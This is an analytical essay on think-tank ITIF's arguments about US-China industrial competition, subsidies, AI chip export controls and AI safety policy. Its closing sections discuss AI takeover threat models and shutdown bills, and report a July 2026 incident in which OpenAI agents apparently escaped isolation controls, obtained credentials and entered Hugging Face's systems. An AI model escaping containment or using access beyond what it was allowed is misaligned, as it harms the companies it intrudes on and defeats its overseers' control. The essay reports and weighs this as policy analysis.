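6. It supports them as they expand abroad, especially in developing countries.

Atkinson's best example is COMAC, a Chinese maker of airliners. No ordinary investor would have challenged Boeing and Airbus, because it meant losing billions of dollars for at least a decade. China covered the losses, pressed foreign suppliers to sell parts to COMAC, and set aside the Chinese market for it. Atkinson expects Boeing and Airbus to lose so many sales that perhaps only one of them survives. That is still a prediction, but the method has already worked in solar panels and commercial drones.

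In the report's summary, Atkinson puts Chinese subsidies at no less than 1.73 percent of GDP, "or over $400 billion per year". Both figures come from CSIS, which estimated China's 2019 spending at $248 billion at market exchange rates and $407 billion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. Atkinson quotes both dollar amounts later in the report, but the summary gives only the larger one and doesn't mention the adjustment.

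The adjusted figure fairly measures how much Chinese labor and construction the money buys. But it overstates what the money buys when a company imports equipment at world prices, as Chinese chipmakers often do.

Comparing shares of GDP avoids this problem. ITIF wants about $100 billion a year in tax incentives and spending for at least a decade. That is about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, which is about $30 trillion, and roughly a fifth of the Chinese share. The money would add to existing American subsidies. Atkinson reports that China's subsidies in 2019 were 4.5 times America's as a share of GDP, which implies an American level of about 0.4 percent. If the definitions match, ITIF's program would raise that to a little over 0.7 percent, still less than half of China's level. These comparisons are imprecise, since a German institute's estimates of the gap between China and large rich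 economies range from three to nine times.

ITIF's warnings have become more dire, but its funding request has not grown. The request is at the low end of the $100 billion to $200 billion a year that ITIF asked for in 2024.

Atkinson thinks low wages add to China's advantage. Pay usually tracks productivity, but he puts the ratio of wages to productivity at 0.24 in China and 0.53 in the United States. He cites "Claude AI", a chatbot, for the statistic on how closely pay tracks productivity across countries, so readers have no source to check.

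### American industry from 2007 to 2022

Most of ITIF's evidence that American power industries are shrinking comes from Ostertag's study. She grouped Census Bureau data on manufacturers into the four categories and compared 2007 with 2022. Sales grew by less than 10 percent in dual-use and enabling industries and by 25 to 35 percent in military and nonstrategic ones, while consumer prices rose 40 percent. Employment fell most in enabling industries, by 19 percent, and dual-use ones, by 17 percent. Adjusted for producer prices, value added (an industry's output minus what it buys from others) fell in every category, and most in enabling industries, by about 31 percent.

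The price adjustment is a serious weakness. Ostertag had no inflation-adjusted data for individual industries, so she used a general price index, which does not reflect how quickly the price of computing power falls. A chip plant can produce far more computing power each year while its sales stay flat. She acknowledged the drawback but said productivity growth probably did not differ much among the four groups.

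Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. If enabling industries lost 19 percent of their workers and 14 percent of their sites, the average number of workers per site should have fallen by about 6 percent, but Ostertag reports that it fell by more than half. Averaging across industries of very different sizes might explain the gap.

The comparison also doesn't show that China caused the decline. The comparison starts just before the financial crisis, and factories also cut jobs when they automate or lose sales to Mexico or Germany. Investment in the military industries rose by more than 50 percent, which Ostertag suggests shows how the others would have done without stiff foreign competition, but the military industries also had the Pentagon as a reliable customer.

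The trend is the reverse outside manufacturing. Employment in dual-use service industries nearly doubled, mostly because software publishers grew by 167 percent. ITIF counts those jobs as part of national power too, so its claim that power industries are "eroding at an alarming rate" holds at most for manufacturing. ITIF's press release, *US “National Power Industries” Are in Deep Jeopardy*, goes beyond the data by listing establishments among the things that fell most steeply in dual-use and enabling industries. Military industries lost over 20 percent of their establishments, while enabling industries lost only 14 percent.

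Ostertag also rejects the usual reasons for wanting more factories. The Roosevelt Institute's *Against Manufacturing Doomerism* (2026) makes the progressive case that each manufacturing job supports four times as many other jobs as a job elsewhere does, and that manufacturing still pays more on average. Ostertag had already argued that extra jobs matter little when the economy is near full employment, because a new factory then hires people who already had work. She is right about this in most years. She also found that manufacturing now pays slightly less, but she used average hourly earnings, and a comparison that allowed for hours, benefits or education might come out differently. The reason for wanting factories matters because a policy meant to create jobs would help furniture makers as readily as makers of machine tools.

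### Whether China's gain is America's loss

Economists who favor open trade would say no to the fourth question. ITIF calls their view consumer-welfare economics because they judge policies by what consumers gain and leave the mix of industries to markets. They see Chinese subsidies as benefiting American shoppers at China's expense. ITIF quotes Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute and Ha Jiming, who called US-China trade "clearly win-win" and wrote that Chinese companies have a right to succeed in any sector, including high technology.

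Atkinson replies that shoppers do gain, but don't consider national power when they buy a phone. Economists already accept this reasoning for armies, which markets would not supply, and Adam Smith made an exception to free trade for industries that defense requires. Extending that exception to the army's suppliers is sensible, but the argument doesn't establish how much power a particular industry provides, which officials would need to know before deciding what to pay for it.

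Atkinson explains how one country's gain becomes another's loss by returning to his 2020 point that a small lead in these industries grows into a large one. A company that loses sales to a subsidized rival has less to spend on its next design, so it falls further behind.

Investors speed up the process. Atkinson measures their gain or loss as

(return on invested capital − cost of capital) × capital invested.

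The Chinese chipmaker SMIC earns about 4.5 percent on its capital, while investors in the world chip industry expect at least 12 percent. An American company with SMIC's returns would have to stop building plants and give the money back to shareholders. SMIC can keep building because the Chinese state supplies cheap loans and accepts low returns.

The argument is convincing for airliners and advanced chips, where only a few companies can survive, but less so for cars, where many do. Atkinson grants that a Chinese cure for Alzheimer's would benefit the world even though it would weaken American drugmakers. One country's gain in market share is always another's loss, because shares add up to 100 percent, but all countries can gain from new knowledge and higher total output.

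He weakens his case by claiming that China's trade surplus lowers GDP in other countries because the formula for GDP subtracts imports. Statisticians subtract imports only because they have already counted them in consumption and investment. He also writes that American monetary and fiscal policy can keep the economy at full employment whatever China does. If so, trade with China mainly changes what Americans make rather than how much, which is enough for his argument.

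Other critics doubt that China's rise will last. John Mueller of the Cato Institute has recommended standing back and letting the contradictions in China's system become apparent. Atkinson calls this denial. He points out that the economist Nicholas Lardy warned in 1998 against extrapolating China's growth, which then sped up. He also argues that China's aging will not matter much for another decade, that its housing slump will pass, and that the Communist Party avoided the Soviet mistake of planning everything.

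One bad forecast proves little, especially since Americans once made the opposite mistake about Japan. Liza Tobin (2025) argued more convincingly, in testimony to a congressional commission, that China could outproduce the United States in a long war even while its economy slows, because it has so much manufacturing capacity. But Chinese savers pay for returns like SMIC's, and slower growth would make the subsidies harder to afford.

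### The aim of not losing

In his November 2025 report, Atkinson argued that the United States and its allies could not win and should aim only to avoid defeat. He repeated this in February 2026 in ITIF's *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, predicting that Chinese firms would come to lead many power industries whatever Washington did. Even if Washington took bold steps, he wrote, "America still will likely lose". His goal is to keep American and allied industries from disappearing.

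He wants a "wartime footing" for this, with power industries taking precedence over market efficiency and redistribution, and with climate and racial equity kept out of the policy. Such measures could be worthwhile even though the cause will probably fail, because keeping half of an industry could be far better than losing all of it. He had earlier proposed to measure success mainly by the American share of world output in these industries. That share will probably fall as China grows, so officials would have the difficult task of deciding how large a fall counts as defeat.

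Atkinson doesn't expect subsidies to be enough. He wrote that domestic policy can only slow the losses, and that stopping them requires the United States and its allies to jointly limit Chinese companies' access to their markets, because no country is large enough to do it alone.

This argument explains most of Atkinson's criticism of President Trump's trade policy. He credits Trump with warning about China but objects that the tariffs protect every industry alike. He complained that the administration was fighting Canada over dairy and wood. He argues that the tariffs also push allies toward China, invite retaliation against American exporters that need world markets, and raise the price of parts for American manufacturers. The administration was also cutting advanced-industry programs that he wanted to expand.

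Atkinson's own plan also has costs, and ITIF acknowledges them. Some goods would be more expensive, the government would spend more and have to show restraint in the rest of the budget, and some investors would earn lower returns. The Peterson Institute objects that buying from many countries brings substantial gains in efficiency. Atkinson answers that dependence on China would cost more. That is plausible for chips or drug ingredients, but less so for an enabling industry such as cars, where families would pay more for decades to keep suppliers that the Pentagon might support directly for less. Atkinson still holds, as he did in 2020, that suppliers serving only the military would cost far too much, but whether they would depends on the part.

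Allies would have to give up cheap Chinese goods and risk Chinese retaliation, while American companies would keep selling in China for some time. Atkinson opposes a sudden break and notes that these sales take revenue from Chinese rivals. Beijing is unlikely to tolerate this for long. European governments may also notice that help for Boeing hurts Airbus. Atkinson replies that the allies cannot hold out against China separately either, which is a good reason for them to cooperate but doesn't settle who would bear the burden.

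### Changing how companies invest

The February report opened a nine-part series called *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War*. Atkinson (2026) makes the series' most ambitious proposal in *Part 3*, published in April. He says that how companies divide their profits between investment and shareholders is the most important policy area in the contest with China.

Atkinson describes a decline in how American companies are run. Founders such as Henry Ford put their companies first and called investors parasites. From the 1930s to the 1970s, professional managers were also fairly free to run companies as they saw fit. Then economists began to teach that a company exists to enrich its shareholders, and corporate raiders targeted managers who held on to cash. Large investment institutions also gained power, as their share of the average American company rose from 13 percent in the early 1980s to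 55 percent by the early 2010s. He thinks companies now pay out money that they should spend on research and factories.

He would replace this system with "national power capitalism", and offers three paths to it:

- tax changes that reward companies for keeping and investing their profits, and discourage payouts to shareholders;
- measures to draw private investors toward a "double bottom line", meaning that they value national power as well as profit;
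- public investment funds for power industries.

The tax changes are the least certain to work, because a company that keeps its profits may spend them on advertising or buying a competitor, while shareholders who receive a payout may invest it in a robotics start-up. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whom Atkinson blames for much of the shift, worried that managers would waste other people's money. Atkinson answers that much of the period's bad management came from antitrust law, which blocked mergers between related businesses and so pushed companies into unrelated ones.

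If American companies return cash to shareholders because Chinese prices have made new plants unprofitable, as his own account of SMIC suggests, a tax on payouts will not make the plants profitable. He recognized this in November 2025, when he wrote that limiting Chinese competition and offering targeted incentives would work better than scolding capitalists. Public funds could at least go directly to power industries, but officials would then be choosing investments, with the difficulties that critics of the CHIPS Act described.

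### Political will

Part 9, the last in the series, is about political will, a problem Atkinson had already described in ITIF's November 2025 report. Business leaders distrust the government, unions bargain for higher wages now at the risk of jobs later, conservatives dislike state action, and progressives dislike helping corporations. Few officials know much about particular industries. The earlier changes in economic policy that he admires followed the War of 1812, the Civil War and World War II. He hopes this change will not need a war, but worries that the industries would be gone by the time a war came.

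ITIF published an anthology in November 2026 and held a conference in Washington on November 17, exactly a year after the first report. By then it was calling these industries "national economic power industries". ITIF's *National Economic Power Conference* (2026) lists speakers including Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of war for industrial base policy, and Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official who spoke on trade partnerships with allies. ITIF again proposed NAITA, now as a quasi-public body modeled on the Export-Import Bank. It also wanted a central role for the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), which it saw as the one part of the government where people accept industrial policy.

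Another session, with the Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg, covered the early Cold War. In its description, ITIF credits American distrust of state power, which Atkinson usually treats as an obstacle, with keeping the country from becoming a "garrison state" and helping it outlast the Soviet Union.

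## What ITIF and like-minded think tanks want for AI, 2025–2026

### AI as an industry and as a tool

ITIF wants American companies to make AI and sell it around the world so that China can't use a lead in the industry as leverage. It wants them to make chips and aircraft for the same reason. It also wants American hospitals, schools and factories to use AI because, like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology that can raise productivity across many industries.

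In a November 2025 ITIF report, Atkinson named AI systems among the national power industries, along with the semiconductors and advanced software he classes as dual-use. The government's industry classification has no separate entry for AI, so most AI developers count as software or data-processing companies. They are therefore not part of the manufacturing decline ITIF describes.

ITIF wants subsidies for chip plants because it thinks investors will build too few of them in the United States. The leading AI developers have had little trouble raising money, which helps explain why ITIF mostly wants fewer restrictions, more users and more public research for AI. When Atkinson gave examples of industries that need their own national strategy, he named semiconductors, drugs, machine tools and robotics, and aerospace, but not AI.

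Atkinson worries about AI as an industry because of how China supports its developers. Beijing steers venture funding to AI companies that private investors have overlooked, gives favored start-ups access to supercomputers, and openly endorses DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers. He argues that if fast-growing countries adopt Chinese systems, American companies could lose customers there and influence over technical standards. He also thinks Chinese developers benefit from data on a huge population with few privacy limits. This data probably matters more for face recognition than for chatbots, which developers train largely on public text.

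ITIF's two aims can conflict. A small American manufacturer may gain as much from a free Chinese model as from an American one, but using the Chinese model helps the Chinese industry. Castro (2026) reported in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that in the year after DeepSeek released its R1 model, new Chinese models were downloaded more than new models from any other country. Atkinson's general rule that power comes before consumers' gains implies giving up some adoption to protect the American industry.

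### Why a lead in AI would not be enough

Atkinson uses the term "innovationists" for people who think the United States can let older industries go as long as it leads in AI and other new fields. One of his examples is Eric Schmidt, founder of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who wrote that the country should focus less on limiting China and more on research, skilled immigration and removing regulatory hurdles.

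Atkinson replied that "America can't fight and win wars with only superior AI". An army also needs missiles, optics and machine tools, and a country with the best AI would still be vulnerable if China cut off its supply of rare earth minerals. He added that Americans had led in developing televisions, solar panels and electric-car batteries, then lost most of the production to other countries.

AI also depends on other industries on the list. ITIF warned that all American data center construction would stop if an invasion of Taiwan cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips. That overstates the danger now that TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, but a long interruption would still do severe damage.

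The argument is convincing for the next few years. It would be weaker if AI came to do most of the engineering in these industries, because a country with much better AI might then design better machine tools and automate its factories enough to offset high wages. Atkinson's view of AI as a general-purpose technology suggests this could happen. But that country would still have to build the factories, and China already has more of them.

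In the same report, Atkinson wrote that the organizing principle of economic policy should be to avoid losing strategic industries. He rejected other aims for that role, including to "keep AI from taking over". This ranking doesn't deny that AI could take over, but it makes sense only if a takeover is very unlikely or other policies would prevent it, because strategic industries would be of little use to a country that had lost control of its AI.

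### The April 2026 roundtable

Atkinson made the case for AI to two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee on April 16, 2026, shortly before he stepped down as president. According to ITIF, he told them that if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than forecasters expect, US GDP would be 22 percent larger by 2045 and annual deficits would be $640 billion lower.

The first figure is compound growth over 20 years:

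1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22

Counting from 2026 leaves only 19 years and a gain of about 21 percent. The deficit figure of $640 billion is also plausible. In an economy of about $30 trillion, a 22 percent gain is $6.6 trillion, so $640 billion is about 10 cents per extra dollar of output. Federal taxes take roughly 17 cents of each dollar, which leaves room for some growth in spending.

The calculation estimates the value of an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth, but it isn't evidence that AI will deliver one. American productivity has grown by roughly 1.5 to 2 percent a year in recent decades, so an extra point would raise that rate by half or more. The calculation also assumes that people who lose their jobs to AI find other work. If many of them don't, productivity growth could rise by the full point while GDP growth rose by less.

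Atkinson treated public fear of job losses mainly as an obstacle. He said two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and 42 percent expect more drawbacks than benefits, while 88 percent of people in China expect more benefits. He thinks the Chinese are right. They may be right about the overall effect, but Americans may still have good reason to worry, because particular workers can lose a lot even when the country gains a lot.

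He also warned that the American lead was not secure. American developers produced 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese developers produced 30. China leads in the number of AI papers, citations and patents, and its share of the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024. American patents have more impact, but Atkinson said China is ahead in the "AI of Things", meaning AI in physical products. He said that if China won, it would gain economic leverage over the United States and probably better weapons. These measures support his claim that the race is close, but they are weaker evidence of who is winning, since one outstanding model can matter more than 20 notable ones.

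### Regulation, data centers and public money

At the roundtable, Atkinson complained about growing opposition to data centers. He said the opposition made little sense because the leading AI developers had all committed to keep their electricity demand from raising consumers' prices. Such a voluntary promise is hard to enforce, especially when a utility spreads the cost of new power lines across all its customers.

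Castro later accepted the need for rules. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, from November 2026, he supported environmental performance standards and protections to make data center operators pay their fair share of electricity costs, but opposed moratoriums on construction. Atkinson's rule that officials should weigh regulations by their effect on power industries would also make data centers easier to build.

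Free-market groups agree with much of this and would remove many of the same rules as ITIF. Atkinson quotes the writer Tanner Greer's account of "dynamists", who believe AI would already have transformed the economy if regulators had not sheltered established companies from competition. But Atkinson considers it "an ideological fantasy" that deregulation and a more supportive culture are enough. Castro wants more federal money for AI safety research and for science that uses AI, support for the government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a national robotics strategy to coordinate investment.

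The free-market objection that officials don't know enough to choose well is weaker here than it was against chip grants, because much of this spending would go to research. Research programs did best in the Peterson Institute's review of fifty years of industrial policy. A robotics strategy is riskier because officials would have to judge which uses of robots deserve help.

Castro would start AI adoption with health care, education and transportation, where he thinks AI can improve services and cut costs. He thinks Third Way, a center-left think tank, focuses too much on protecting workers through retraining and a stronger safety net. He would rather help businesses redesign jobs and move workers into more productive ones. But workers who lose their jobs before new ones exist need the safety net first, and Castro accepts that it has a role.

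The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that strategies of this kind assume that investment in AI serves the public. ITIF's best answer, based on Atkinson's figures, is that a larger economy produces more tax revenue and cheaper medical care helps patients whoever owns the software. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because a hospital that saves money with AI may keep the savings, and a country can build many data centers without its schools getting better. ITIF's adoption proposals address this problem more directly than its defense of data centers does.

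### Selling AI chips to China

ITIF disagrees most with other critics of China about export controls on AI chips. The US government has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but its policy has been erratic. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described the changes in congressional testimony in June 2026. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025. It allowed them again in July, the month its AI Action Plan called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. In December it approved sales of the more capable H200.

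Supporters of tighter controls argue that developers need huge numbers of chips to train and run AI, and that China cannot make enough. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the total computing power of the AI chips that Huawei and Nvidia produce. Even on generous assumptions, including a fivefold rise in Huawei's chip output from 2025 to 2027, Huawei's total would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. For Huawei's share to fall that far, Nvidia's total would have to grow more than twelvefold, even if Huawei's chips became no more powerful. The 2027 figure therefore depends on a very fast American expansion, but Huawei would still be far behind if that expansion were much slower.

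On the day of Atkinson's roundtable, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, asked a different House panel to keep the export controls and close their loopholes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), he compared selling China the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race.

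ITIF replies that the controls are helping China build a rival industry. Castro points out that five years ago, Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology and wrote their software for Nvidia's programming platform. Now many of them design their products for Chinese chips, because they can't build a business on a supplier that Washington might cut off at any time. He concedes that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse chips, but he doesn't count delay as success.

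Atkinson and three colleagues gave Huawei as an example in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026). They reported that its share of the world telecom equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024, despite American sanctions. American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Atkinson and his colleagues argued that export controls worked better against the Soviet Union, which was less able to make substitutes and had no companies ready to take the lost sales. The West also coordinated those controls through a formal body, COCOM, which had 17 members at its height.

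Some of ITIF's own evidence counts against the claim that export controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency. Atkinson's November 2025 report dates China's plan for a complete domestic chip industry to 2014, with a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2030. Huawei had begun preparing for American restrictions by 2012. The controls probably sped up an existing effort, as CSIS's *Export Controls* also concludes, but China would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway.

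The lost sales may also matter less for AI chips than for telecom parts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster innovation, notes that Nvidia had a $500 billion backlog of orders for its newest chips and that its chief executive expected demand to exceed supply. Chinese orders for older chips also strain the same supply chain. A company that can sell everything it makes loses little revenue by giving up one market, although it may still lose Chinese programmers to a rival platform.

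Loosening the controls may not win those programmers back. Brookings reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but that none had received a chip by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. Castro acknowledges that Chinese officials have resisted a return to American suppliers. The sales ITIF wants to recover may therefore depend more on Beijing than on Washington.

Much of the disagreement is about timescale. If the next few years of AI development will matter most, a delay of two or three years is very valuable, even if it leads to a stronger Huawei later. If the contest will last for decades, as ITIF usually describes it, a stronger Huawei matters more than the delay.

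Atkinson and his colleagues at ITIF would keep export controls for cases where the Commerce Department is certain that China cannot get similar technology at home or from another country. Nvidia's best chips seem to meet that test, at least in the quantities China needs. ITIF also wants a new version of COCOM and better tracking of smuggled goods, on which Alperovitch agrees. It would continue to admit most Chinese AI researchers to the United States, with better screening, and cites a study in which 87 of 100 who were studying there in 2019 still lived there in 2025.

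Other supporters of industrial policy have looked for conditions to attach to chip sales. *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), which American Compass published with the Institute for Progress and two other groups, has a chapter on "conditional export controls" for AI chips. ITIF's doubts about tighter controls suit Nvidia, one of its donors.

### The dispute over slowing down

On safety, however, Castro has publicly disagreed with the heads of companies that fund ITIF. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported slowing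 down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development.

In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Castro answered that the 10 percent figure has no empirical basis, because no AI has ever tried to wipe out humanity and there is no model for converting current capabilities into a probability of extinction. He added that the scenario requires AI to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain enough autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome every remaining obstacle. He compared the warnings to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

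He is right that nobody can measure this probability, but that is as much a reason to doubt a very low estimate as a high one. An outcome that depends on five steps is not necessarily negligible. If each step had a 63 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the total would be about 10 percent. The collider is a poor comparison because physicists had direct evidence that it was safe. Cosmic rays with more energy than the machine produces have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and there is no similar record for superintelligent AI.

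Atkinson reasons differently about China, where he favors acting against the threat even if it is probably exaggerated. People who want to slow AI development make the same argument about extinction, so ITIF would need to explain why it supports far-reaching precautions against China but not against extinction.

Castro does want more testing, containment, monitoring and alignment research, and he adds that better AI would give safety researchers better tools. This is true, but researchers also need time to use those tools before companies build something more dangerous.

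Atkinson made a stronger argument for ITIF's position at the roundtable. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, he argued, China could end up with both the dangerous technology and the better weapons. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a large lead in computing power would let the United States slow down without falling behind. Chip controls are one way to keep that lead, so by casting doubt on them, ITIF makes the outcome it warns about more likely.

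### Shutdown orders

Two days after Castro's article, his colleague David Kertai wrote about proposals to let the government order AI companies to shut down their systems. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem*, he described a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Senate bill from John Kennedy that had just failed, and an order from California's governor asking for recommendations. Supporters want humans always to be able to stop an AI that threatens lives, national security or critical infrastructure.

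Kertai objected that hackers would try to seize the shutdown mechanism or send false orders. A company may also be better off canceling an AI agent's passwords or cutting its network access than turning off the whole model. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download may be unable to shut down other people's copies.

He used an incident to show the limits of a shutdown. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around the controls isolating them, reached the internet, obtained credentials and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not publicly link the activity to its own systems for four days. Even after stopping the agents, it had to cancel credentials and rebuild damaged systems.

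The incident does show that a shutdown order is only part of the answer. It also weakens Castro's case, since he had described AI systems getting around restrictions as something researchers had seen in controlled environments. In this incident, agents escaped containment and gained access to another company's computers, which are parts of two steps he listed.

Kertai's last objection is that shutdown powers make foreign customers doubt that they can rely on American AI. He points out that the Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the department did so without any of the proposed laws, and a law that specified who can order a shutdown, and on what evidence, might reassure customers more than leaving officials to improvise.

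### Two coalitions in Congress

By November 2026 Castro saw a choice between two alliances. One would unite progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, as Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon have done in a movement they call "pro-human". Castro expects this alliance to favor data center moratoriums, pauses in AI development, broad regulation and heavy taxes on AI companies. The other would unite members of both parties who want more AI with what he calls sensible safeguards. He cites the Democratic governors of Massachusetts and Michigan, who have resisted blanket opposition to data centers, and Republicans who have begun to address electricity costs.

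The division leaves out many people, including executives such as Amodei who are building AI but also want to slow it down. A member of Congress could support more AI in hospitals, a pause in training the most powerful models and strict limits on chip sales, and still fit neither coalition. The division is also awkward for ITIF because Castro counts a public stake in AI companies' wealth among the restrictive coalition's ideas, while Atkinson wants public investment funds for power industries, which include AI. Atkinson's funds would aim to build up the companies, while the populists' funds would aim to share out their profits, but a fund that owned stock in a successful AI company could do both.
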